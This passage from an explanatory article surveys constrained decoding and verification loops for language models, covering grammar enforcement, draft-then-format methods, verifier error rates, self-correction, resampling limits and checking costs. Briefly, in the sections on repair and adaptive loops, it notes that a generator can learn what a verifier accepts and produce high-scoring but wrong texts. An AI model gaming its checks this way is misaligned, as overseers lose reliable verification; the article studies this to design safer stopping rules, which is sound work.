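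This may also explain why Lee and colleagues found most of the loss at the prompt. A model that follows a request for JSON starts reasoning inside JSON straight away, and its accuracy falls at that point, while a model that does not follow the request keeps its accuracy until blocking forces it to comply. But this does not explain the result on school mathematics, where the 14-billion-parameter model gave valid and correct answers 91.1% of the time when asked for the format and 86.4% when the software enforced it. The inequality would rule out this fall too under equal conditions.

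The two teams also disagree about tight schemas. Nguyen and colleagues found that restricting the type of answer helped. Reddy and colleagues found that allowing only whole numbers as answers to school mathematics problems lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 45.9%. They also report a fall from 81.6% to 63.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but their main results give 81.6% as the 7-billion-parameter model's score. Those results give 73.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the true fall may be nearer 10 points.

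### Drafting freely first

Reddy and colleagues address this by having the model write an unconstrained draft, then adding the draft to the prompt and generating the structured version with blocking. The draft makes the required content and format more probable, so the checker has less to block. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15% to 39% for the smallest model and from 86% to 95% for the largest.

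The second step sometimes turns a correct draft into a wrong final answer, perhaps because it rewrites all of the working instead of just copying the answer. In the four models examined, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, while at most 3% of wrong drafts did.

In an earlier paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that lets a model reason freely and then write a short structured answer in the same pass. The software starts enforcing the format when the model produces a trigger token, such as its end marker. In their later tests, the method added fewer than 15 tokens. Llama 3 8B got 71.0% of the last-letters problems right this way, compared with 2.0% when it had to put its reasoning inside the JSON.

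Drafting first may help with prose too. Reddy and colleagues compared summaries of at most 256 tokens written directly with ones compressed from a longer draft. A language model judge preferred the compressed drafts about 80% of the time. Because the constraint was a length limit rather than a grammar, this is stronger evidence that planning before compressing helps than it is for their account of blocking.

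### When the rules do not fit the model's habits

The inequality protects a correct answer only if the constraint allows the text the model would use to write it. Constraints on code often block that text. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a checker that blocks syntax errors and mismatched data types in TypeScript, a programming language. Six models nearly always wrote more working programs without the checker. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, passed all the tests on 82.3% of the problems without it and 72.3% with it.

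The checker was too strict because it rejected calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. In one problem, the model's natural solution was to call `isPalindrome` and define it afterwards. The checker accepted "is" but blocked "Palindrome", so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other attempts, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that compiled correctly.

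Training the models to write code that the checker accepts narrowed the gap. Qwen's score with the checker rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its 82.0% without the checker. The alternative is to fix the checker, which is easier in a simple language. Biagiola and colleagues wrote a complete grammar for TOML, a configuration file format, and then made small cuts to it. The scores are the share of files that matched the reference exactly.

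| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Grammar with no space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The space before the equals sign has no effect in TOML, but forbidding it made the largest model almost useless, mostly because the model ran out of time. Forbidding comments, a seemingly bigger restriction, changed almost nothing. A designer can't tell from the grammar alone which rule will cause trouble, because that depends on what the model usually writes.

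The same problem can arise outside code. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words, allowing only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, even though the allowed words could express either judgement.

### Model size and room to reason

Enforcement can help small models most because they make the most syntax errors. Gemma 2 2B gained 17 points from the complete TOML grammar, while the 80-billion-parameter model had almost no syntax errors to fix. But having to reason inside a format may also hurt small models most. Nguyen and colleagues extended the last-letters task to eight names and compared reasoning inside JSON with reasoning freely before giving a JSON answer. They enforced the format and length of the answer in both cases.

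| Model | Working inside JSON | Working freely first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.7% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 83.9% |

The gap is widest for the smallest model, but it does not shrink steadily as models get larger. In Lee and colleagues' tests, requesting a format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 5.8 points and Qwen3-8B's by 6.6. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored one to three points higher on average, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size. Enforcing a format can still lower such models' scores sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, but did not fall when it enforced JSON. None of these experiments included the largest current models, for which the average loss is probably small.

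The evidence that giving a model room to reason matters is stronger. In Ray's smaller test of four models, 26.8% of outputs were valid and correct when the schema had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a field for reasons, and 40.7% when the model reasoned freely before the software applied the schema. Tasks that need little reasoning, such as classification, often gain from a constraint, although the calendar task is an unexplained exception. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also supports the view that many reported losses have other causes, citing a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

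Letting a model think freely before it answers may not always prevent a loss of accuracy. Reddy and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, applying blocking only to its answer, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. When a second model wrote the structured answer from the finished draft, accuracy was 62.6%. Nguyen and colleagues saw no such loss when they switched to blocking within a single pass, so the result may depend on how the software handles the switch.

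## How do verification loops work, and when do they let errors through?

In a verification loop, a model writes a draft, a verifier checks it, and the loop releases the draft only if it passes. The verifier can be anything that accepts or rejects a text, including a calculator, another language model or a human editor. Blocking tokens works for rules that a program can apply to unfinished text, such as the form of a date. A verification loop can handle requirements that blocking tokens can't, such as a correct total or a summary that matches its source.

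### One pass through the loop

In the invented advertisement for the bridge walk, the family's tickets came to $145 instead of $155. A loop could catch this error as follows:

1. The model writes the advertisement.
2. A program reads the prices and the family's size from the finished text and calculates the total.
3. The program compares its result with the total in the draft.
4. If the two agree, the software releases the text. Here they differ, so it sends the model an error message and asks for a repair, asks for a new draft, or gives up.

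The second step has to reach the answer independently. If the model checks its own work, it might repeat the mistake that led it to 145, which a calculator will not do.

Every loop also needs a limit on attempts, because the model may never produce a draft that passes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, gave models up to ten attempts at each problem and kept the last one if all ten failed. Keeping a failed attempt is reasonable in an experiment on average accuracy, but a system with a hard constraint has to publish nothing or fall back on something safe, such as a template.

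### Starting again, choosing the best and repairing

Rejection sampling throws away each failed draft and starts again from the same prompt. This may take many drafts, though a prefix verifier can sometimes stop a draft early if it can no longer pass.

Best-of-N selection writes a fixed number of drafts, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. It returns something even when every draft is wrong, so it is a soft constraint unless the designer also sets a minimum score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that, as the number of drafts grows, accuracy depends on how often the verifier's very highest scores go to right answers. For short answers, a common alternative is to return the answer that most drafts agree on. When Llama 3 8B attempted competition mathematics problems many times, at least one draft was right for 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was right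 for only about 43%.

In repair, the software keeps the failed draft and asks the model to fix the error described in the error message. This makes sense for a 500-word text with one wrong total. But the model may introduce another error while fixing the total, so the software has to check the whole text again. Each error message also gives the model information about what the verifier will accept, which can become a problem over many rounds.

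### What the verifier rests on

The most reliable verifiers run code or check a proof. A proof checker never accepts a proof with an invalid step. Running a program on test cases is weaker, because the tests cover only some possible inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a function that was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

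A database lookup comes next. Even when the records are accurate, the software has to match each sentence to the right one.

Trained models rank below that. They can judge things that no formal rule covers, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point, but they can be fooled, and the same text often fools several of them. According to Iyengar, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

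A model is usually the weakest verifier of its own answers. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

This ranking is only rough. A careful lookup can easily be better than a poor set of tests, and many verifiers combine several types.

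### How many accepted texts are right

A verifier can make two kinds of error: it can reject a right draft or accept a wrong one. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, t the chance that a right draft passes, and f the chance that a wrong draft passes. Counting both kinds of draft, the acceptance probability is

s = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Only the first part comes from right drafts, so

share of accepted texts that are right = p × t ÷ s

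Suppose the verifier passes 95% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones, and a fifth of the drafts are right. Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are right and 190 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong and 40 of those pass. So 190 of the 230 accepted drafts, or 83%, are right.

Now suppose the task is harder and only one draft in a hundred is right. Out of 1,000 drafts, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. On average, the verifier passes 9.5 of the right drafts and 49.5 of the wrong ones. Only 16% of the drafts it accepts (9.5 ÷ 59) are therefore right, even though the verifier is as good as before.

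A drop of this size can easily happen when a text has many requirements, because a draft is correct only if it meets all of them. With ten independent requirements, lowering the success rate on each from 85% to 63% cuts the share of correct drafts from about 20% to about 1%.

The number of drafts does not appear in the formula for the share. It affects only how likely the loop is to release something. Iyengar gives the chance that a loop with at most N drafts releases a right text:

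(p × t ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The table applies this to the two examples.

| Share of drafts that are right | Drafts allowed | Releases a right text | Releases a wrong text | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 20% | 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 20% | 100 | 83% | 17% | under 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 10 | 7% | 38% | 54% |
| 1% | 100 | 16% | 84% | under 1% |

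On the harder task, extra drafts mostly lead the loop to return a wrong text where it would otherwise have returned nothing. To get back to 83%, the designer would have to cut the verifier's false acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.2%. Harder requirements therefore need better verifiers, and more drafts cannot make up for a poor one.

### Adding a second verifier

One way to get a better verifier is to combine two. *Odds Law* (2026) states the formula in terms of odds, meaning the number of right texts for each wrong one:

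odds after the check = odds before the check × t ÷ f

The verifier in the example multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. On the harder task, it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, which is the 16% above. A second verifier of the same quality would multiply them by 19 again, giving 361 to 99, or 78%. A verifier that passes right and wrong drafts equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

The second factor of 19 requires the verifiers to err independently, meaning that a wrong draft that passes the first is no more likely than any other wrong draft to pass the second. Language models often don't meet this condition because many of them accept the same plausible mistakes.

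Taking a majority vote among several judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose each judge passes a right answer with probability 0.9 and a very plausible wrong one with probability 0.7. A majority of three judges passes them with probabilities 0.972 and 0.784. The right answer's chance of passing rises by 8% and the wrong one's by 12%, so the share falls. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the share exactly when they raise the chance of passing proportionally more for wrong answers than for right ones, and finds that real judges met this condition on competition mathematics but not on a set of difficult science questions.

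### The limits of resampling

In 2024 many researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by retrying until its answer passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems. They used each problem's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct.

Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and no number of attempts could close that gap. The models are now old, but the limit applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong texts, because it follows from the formula.

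False acceptances still occur with a stronger generator. More capable models write fewer wrong programs, but Iyengar found on three sets of programming problems that a wrong program was more likely to pass if it came from a more capable model.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a loop should make if a wrong program does harm. They counted a right program as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss, and no program as 0. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even when they ignored computing time. With a loss of 4, releasing a program is better than releasing none only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

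The best limit on attempts was low because problems differ in difficulty. A model usually solves the easy ones within a few attempts. The remaining problems are mostly hard, and a program that passes on its fortieth attempt is more likely to contain an error the tests missed than one that passes early. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-marked accepted solutions, they found more false acceptances among problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the number of false acceptances.

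The best number of attempts therefore depends on the task, the generator and the verifier. Iyengar suggests marking a small sample of drafts by hand, using it to estimate the error rates, and then calculating how to divide the budget between drafts and checks. In tests on seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark.

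### When to stop a loop that adapts

A low limit on attempts gives some protection against errors, even when the task's difficulty is unknown. If a wrong draft passes 5% of the time, a loop of three independent drafts releases a wrong text at most 3 × 5 = 15% of the time.

This calculation fails when the generator adapts to the verifier's responses. The generator may then find texts that score well but are wrong, so the false acceptance rate rises from round to round. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a method for deciding when such a loop can stop. The method needs a log of past runs in which a slower, more reliable check has labelled every proposal right or wrong.

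At each round, the software compares the verifier's recent scores for a new proposal with the scores that wrong proposals received at the same round of past runs. Suppose the log has 99 such sets of scores. The software assigns weights that add up to 1 across these sets and the new one, giving more weight to sets that look typical of right proposals. It then multiplies the new proposal's weight by 100. If the new proposal is wrong, nothing distinguishes it in advance from the other 99, so the result averages at most 1, which means it reaches 20 at most one time in 20. A high value is therefore good evidence that the proposal is right.

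Each round is another chance to make a mistake, so the method divides the permitted error among the rounds. If a 10% limit is divided evenly among 30 rounds, a single proposal would need a value of 300 to reach the threshold, but a log with 99 wrong proposals can't produce a value that high. The researchers therefore use a second set of labelled runs to work out how far they can safely relax the threshold.

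The method was tested on protein design. A generator proposed a three-dimensional structure to hold a small functional part of a protein in place. The fast verifier designed eight amino-acid sequences for each structure, used a program called ESMFold to predict how each would fold, and scored how well the prediction matched the proposed structure. Each run had 30 rounds of eight proposals, and from the second round on, half the proposals built on the previous round's best. The correctness of the designs was judged using AlphaFold 3, a slower and more accurate predictor.

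Hegazy and colleagues made 300 labelled runs for each of two generators and tested the stopping rule on each run in turn, using the other 299 as the log. With looser limits, the rule returned more designs and made more false acceptances. Collecting up to ten designs instead of one barely changed the share that was false. In a simpler simulation, where the verifier gradually shifted its rewards towards a wrong target, the false share averaged 8.2% under a limit of 10%.

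The limit is an average over runs, and a run that releases nothing counts as having no false acceptances. If half of the runs release nothing and the others release one design each, a 10% limit allows up to 20% of the released designs to be wrong. The method also assumes that new runs resemble the logged ones, so a new generator would probably need a new log. AlphaFold 3's results are also predictions, so a design it accepts might still fail in a laboratory.

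### Asking a model to correct itself

The simplest loop has no separate verifier, and the software just prompts the model to review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this made answers worse. GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two.

Earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. The difference was larger for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Its score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the software stopped at the right answer, but fell to 38.1% when the model had to decide when to stop.

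Another apparent gain came from a poor first prompt. On a task where the model had to include given concepts in a text, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) suggests that models had trouble finding mistakes but could repair them once shown where they were. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 models without special training in reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error seemed to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models evidently had the ability to correct it but did not use it.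 These errors were mostly planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

Newer reasoning models check their answers without being prompted, using phrases like "wait". Lu and colleagues found such phrases in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's, which may explain why a further self-check added so little for the stronger models. Much of this built-in checking also seems to achieve little. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), most of it confirms the first answer, and usually less than 2% of it corrects a wrong one.

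Self-correction does work on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that require finding a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors and changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's score, for example, rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Gains were smaller or absent on tasks that were harder to check. Self-correction was therefore most effective on puzzles that had the least need for it, because an ordinary program can check them perfectly.

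### When a second pass pays off

A second pass can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the balance as

change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama 3.1 70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, had a recovery rate of 35% and a harm rate of 5.4%. Those rates would improve the accuracy of any model that started below about 87%. Llama started at 89%, so its accuracy fell by a percentage point.

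Across 29 open models and three tasks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases. Accuracy sometimes rose a lot even though revision also made a sizeable share of correct answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on school mathematics but changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. It started at only 17.4%, far below its normal score when it can show its working, so some of the gain may have come from having more room to work through the problems.

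Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, splits the two rates further. A loop that repairs errors helps only if

(1 − p) × c × r > p × a × b

Here c is the chance that the verifier catches an error, and r is the chance that the model then fixes it. The chance that the verifier flags a correct answer is a, and b is the chance that the model then breaks that answer by trying to fix it. In the paper, the company Leni studies its own product, an AI business analyst, but it gives unusually full figures for a loop in commercial use.

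The main test had 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each workbook, a separate program recalculated the formulas, and a small trained model compared the results with the instructions. If the small model found a problem, Claude tried to fix it. The whole system scored 91.25%, 11 points above Claude's own score on a public leaderboard. Dastidar attributes 9.5 of those points to better prompts and tools and only 1.5 to verification.

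The loop ran on 397 tasks, and Claude's first version was wrong in 40 of them. The verifier caught 8 of these, and Claude fixed 6. The verifier accepted the other 32, a false acceptance rate of 80%. It raised no false alarms, so the loop did no harm. Of the accepted workbooks, 92% were right, because 90% had been right before the check. If only a fifth of the drafts had been right, about 24% of the workbooks accepted by the same verifier would have been right. The recalculation was exact, so the weak point may have been the comparison, where a model had to judge whether the numbers met the request. Dastidar had not yet traced the causes of the 32 missed errors.

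When Claude did the comparison itself, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This was a single run, and the small model had been trained specifically for the job, so the result does not show how much independence alone mattered.

A model can check its own work better if it has evidence to check it against. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had the same model write ten drafts of a business document and then check them, with access to the source files and tools for recalculating figures. The model investigated claims that differed between drafts, looked for errors in claims the drafts shared, and revised the best draft. Compared with a single draft, this raised average scores by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

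Checking the values that the drafts agreed on was worthwhile, because in one set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, 34% of the values that appeared in all ten of Claude's drafts were wrong. In the paper's example, two of three drafts give a company's revenue as 100 million and the third gives 120 million, which the final accounts confirm. All three drafts give the currency as US dollars, but the accounts are in euros.

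## Why do stricter checks take more generation time?

A verification loop spends time on every draft, including the ones it rejects. Stricter checks can increase the total time in three ways. With more requirements, fewer drafts are correct. A stricter verifier rejects more correct drafts, usually because it is set to accept fewer incorrect ones. A deeper check, such as looking up every claim instead of a few, takes longer each time it runs.

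### The cost of an accepted text

Suppose a draft costs g to write and c to check, and passes with probability s, the acceptance probability. Let E be the expected cost of getting one accepted text. The loop always spends g + c on the first draft. With probability 1 − s that draft fails, and the loop is back where it started, with the same expected cost ahead of it:

E = (g + c) + (1 − s) × E

Solving for E gives

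expected cost per accepted text = (g + c) ÷ s

If a share s of drafts pass, an accepted text takes 1 ÷ s drafts on average. Writing and checking can be measured in seconds, dollars or tokens. If each takes 1 unit per draft and half of the drafts pass, an accepted text takes 4 units on average. Adding requirements until only a quarter of the drafts pass doubles this to 8. A verifier that rejects half of the drafts it used to accept has the same effect, and so does a deeper check that takes 3 units instead of 1.

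An accepted text may still be wrong. On the harder task in the previous section, where one draft in a hundred was correct, the loop generates about 17 drafts for each text it accepts, but about 105 for each correct text it accepts.

A limit on attempts does not change the average number of drafts per accepted text. A loop that gives up after ten drafts generates fewer drafts per request but also releases fewer texts, and the two effects cancel exactly. Differences in difficulty between requests do change the average. If half of the requests pass 90% of the time and the other half 10%, a loop that continues until every request succeeds needs (1 ÷ 0.9 + 1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 2, or about 5.6 drafts per text, because the hard requests use up most of them. If every request passed 50% of the time, which is the same average pass rate, the loop would need only two drafts per text.

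### Twenty slots and a hundred

Suppose a text has slots for facts such as names, dates and prices, a model fills each slot correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the verifier makes no mistakes. A draft with 20 slots has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of being entirely right, so the loop needs about 2.8 drafts on average. With 100 slots the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the loop needs about 169 drafts, each five times as long.

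The model needs far fewer attempts if the software checks each slot as the model writes it, because the model then redoes only the wrong slot. Each slot takes 1 ÷ 0.95 attempts on average, so 20 slots take about 21 attempts and 100 slots take about 105. The table shows the number of slot attempts under each method.

| Method | 20 slots | 100 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished draft and start again if any slot is wrong | 56 | 16,890 |
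| Check each slot and start the whole text again at the first error | 36 | 3,358 |
| Check each slot and rewrite only the wrong ones | 21 | 105 |

Stopping early cuts the generation time for the long text to a fifth, but keeping the slots that are already right saves much more. A more accurate model also saves time because it needs fewer drafts. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each slot right, checking only finished drafts takes 2.7 drafts on average for a text with 100 slots. At 99.9%, it takes 1.1.

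These figures change when errors cluster, for example because the model misread the source table. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of drafts, 1.05 drafts are enough on average for any number of slots. But a model can also average 95% by always filling 19 slots correctly and always failing on the twentieth, in which case none of the three methods ever finishes.

Slots can also constrain each other, as in the earlier $100 budget example. Checking them one by one can then lead to a dead end unless the checker is a prefix verifier.

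### The most a prefix verifier can save

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, worked out how large the saving can be in extreme cases. They count calls to the model, with one call for each token it generates. In their simplest example, a model writes D bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only valid text is all zeros. A whole draft is valid with probability 1 ÷ 2ᴰ, so rejection sampling needs 2ᴰ drafts on average:

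expected calls with rejection sampling = D × 2ᴰ

With a perfect prefix verifier, the software can redraw each bit until it is 0, which takes two calls on average:

expected calls with a prefix verifier = 2D

For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. The calculation is the same as in the slot example, but with a success rate of 50% per slot instead of 95%.

Botta and colleagues also proved that some tasks take exponentially many calls whatever method the software uses. In their proof, a valid text has D bits and an even number of 1s, which is easy to check. The model picks the first D − 1 bits at random. It then adds a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence, where the last bit makes it even. The task is to produce the only valid text that this model could have written.

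The model always gives 0 and 1 equal probability after sequences shorter than D − 1 bits, so those sequences reveal nothing about the secret. Testing a sequence of D − 1 bits rules out only that sequence, so the software has to search through 2ᴰ⁻¹ candidates one at a time. The paper gives 2ᴰ⁻¹ as the minimum expected number of calls. That seems too high by a factor of about two, since a search in random order finds the secret halfway through on average. The number still doubles with each extra bit.

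A prefix verifier that checked only the even-number rule would not help here, because every unfinished sequence can still end up with an even number of 1s. The verifier would also have to account for which endings the model can produce.

### Easy to check, hard to write

Generation can be hard even when the model's workings are fully visible. Suppose a shop wants to advertise a gift basket whose items cost exactly $100. Adding up the prices of a proposed basket is easy, but 40 products can make about a trillion different baskets. Choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact target is a form of the knapsack problem. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

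Botta and colleagues turn any knapsack problem into a generation task. Each text is a row of 0s and 1s that records which numbers to include, and it is valid if the included numbers add up to the target. The model gives every row some probability, so it rules none out. A method that always produced a valid row quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. A perfect prefix verifier would make the task easy, but only by solving the knapsack problem itself. After the first few choices, it would have to determine whether some of the remaining numbers add up to exactly what is left of the target.

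These results are about the worst cases, which are rare in ordinary text. The gift basket problem is easy in practice. With prices in whole cents, there are only 10,000 possible totals up to $100, so a program can record which totals are reachable with the first product, then with the first two, and so on, using about 400,000 entries for 40 products. The paper's appendix mentions this method, which becomes too slow only when the numbers are very large.

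Most requirements also allow many valid wordings, and a trained model does not choose among texts at random. A restaurant description can give the right price range in hundreds of ways, and a good model gives most of its probability to them. Neither theorem predicts how many drafts such a description needs, but a developer can estimate the number by generating a hundred drafts and counting how many pass. The theorems do show that a requirement can be simple to state and check but very slow to satisfy.

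### Going back a few tokens

The theory assumes a perfect prefix verifier, but for their experiments Botta and colleagues trained small, imperfect ones that read a language model's internal values. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the software deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices and continues generating. A quota limits how often it can do this.

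They first trained a small model to write sequences of 32 round and square brackets that close in the right order, as in "[()]", then gave it openings with an unusual mix of brackets. On openings that had previously led to errors, the model finished correctly 33% of the time by itself and 92% of the time with the verifier and up to four deletions of six tokens each.

In a separate test, the researchers forced one deletion just before each known error. Deleting one token raised accuracy only to 37%, while deleting eight raised it to 79%, so the text had often gone wrong well before the visible mistake. The gain was smaller on 10,000 new openings, where errors fell from 240 to 179. In all 225 of the remaining failures the researchers examined, the software had used up its quota.

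They then asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 800 tests of a short Python function and counted the distinct correct ones. For comparison, they tried line-by-line best-of-N selection, in which the model writes several versions of each line and the software keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Correct and distinct | Model calls | Calls per correct, distinct test |
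|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 38,231 | 72 |
| Going back, up to four times by four tokens | 71.4% | 39,443 | 69 |
| Best of two versions of each line | 68.4% | 39,364 | 72 |
| Best of four | 62.3% | 65,496 | 131 |
| Best of eight | 55.9% | 122,933 | 275 |

Going back used only 3% more calls than ordinary sampling. The difference in quality is uncertain because the 66.0% has a standard error of 4.2 points. The evidence is stronger without nucleus sampling, where going back raised the score from 50.4% to 63.9%. Best-of-eight used three times as many calls and did worse, perhaps because the highest-scoring lines were often repeats.

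CodeLlama scored 71.9% with a perfect verifier, almost the same as with the trained one, so most of the remaining errors came from the model. Backtracking ten tokens instead of four lowered the score to 62.2%. The researchers suspect that rewriting more text than necessary gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

### Small errors over a long text

A prefix verifier that is nearly right can still distort a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and a valid text has no *c*. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high for every text that ends in *a*, and the software picks letters according to those scores. The texts are all valid, but 52.4% of their letters are *a* instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice in a text of 100 letters. In 10,000 letters it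 is nearly five times the usual random variation, so almost none of the texts look as if they were drawn fairly from the valid ones.

To fix this, their software randomly either adds a token or deletes the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's scores. They prove that this method can get as close as desired to the exact conditional distribution, even when the scores for unfinished texts are off by a constant factor, as long as the final check is exact.

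In the version Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the number of steps this correction takes grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, and a known improvement reduces this to the square. A text ten times as long therefore takes about 1,000 times as much work, or about 100 times with the improvement, whereas writing forwards with a prefix verifier takes about ten times as much. In their experiments, they stopped as soon as a text was complete, which is faster but can bring back some of the distortion. The extra work is probably not worthwhile for someone who needs one valid text and not a fair sample.

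### What checking costs compared with writing

Counting only calls to the model leaves out the work of checking its output. A modern grammar engine adds little work, but checking facts can take far more work than writing them down. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared writing and checking for articles by seven language models. The checker was an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and searched the web.

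| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 cents | 17.89 cents | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12.4 |

The researchers estimated the checking costs from the agent's activity and list prices. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two thirds of the cost. The ratio varies so widely mostly because the price of writing does.

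At Sonnet 4.5's prices, a loop in which half of the articles passed would cost about 39 cents per accepted article, including 36 cents for checking. Making the writing free would save less than 3 cents, while raising the pass rate from 50% to 60% would save more than 6 cents. A more expensive writer can therefore easily lower the total if more of its articles pass.

Checking facts is also slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, VeriScore, that splits a text into separate claims and searches for evidence on each one. For an average response, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to find the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. VeriFastScore instead searches for evidence on each sentence, then finds and judges all the claims in one call to a trained model.

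Companies that check answers before customers see them usually need a fast check. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier that gives a single verdict, allow or block. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that monitors text as the model writes it. Amazon sells a slower check for chatbots that answer questions about rules, such as an airline's refund policy, which An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The check translates the policy into logical rules in advance. Three separate model calls then each translate the chatbot's answer into logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

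| Check | What it does each time | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | Gives one verdict | 19 to 25 ms (median) |
| *ADTGuard* | Monitors a response of 1,024 tokens | 2.4 s, added to 19.3 s |
| Amazon's check | Translates an answer three times and runs a solver | 5 to 15 s on average |
| VeriFastScore | Searches for each sentence and makes one model call | About 15 s |
| VeriScore | Makes about 60 model calls and searches | About 100 s |

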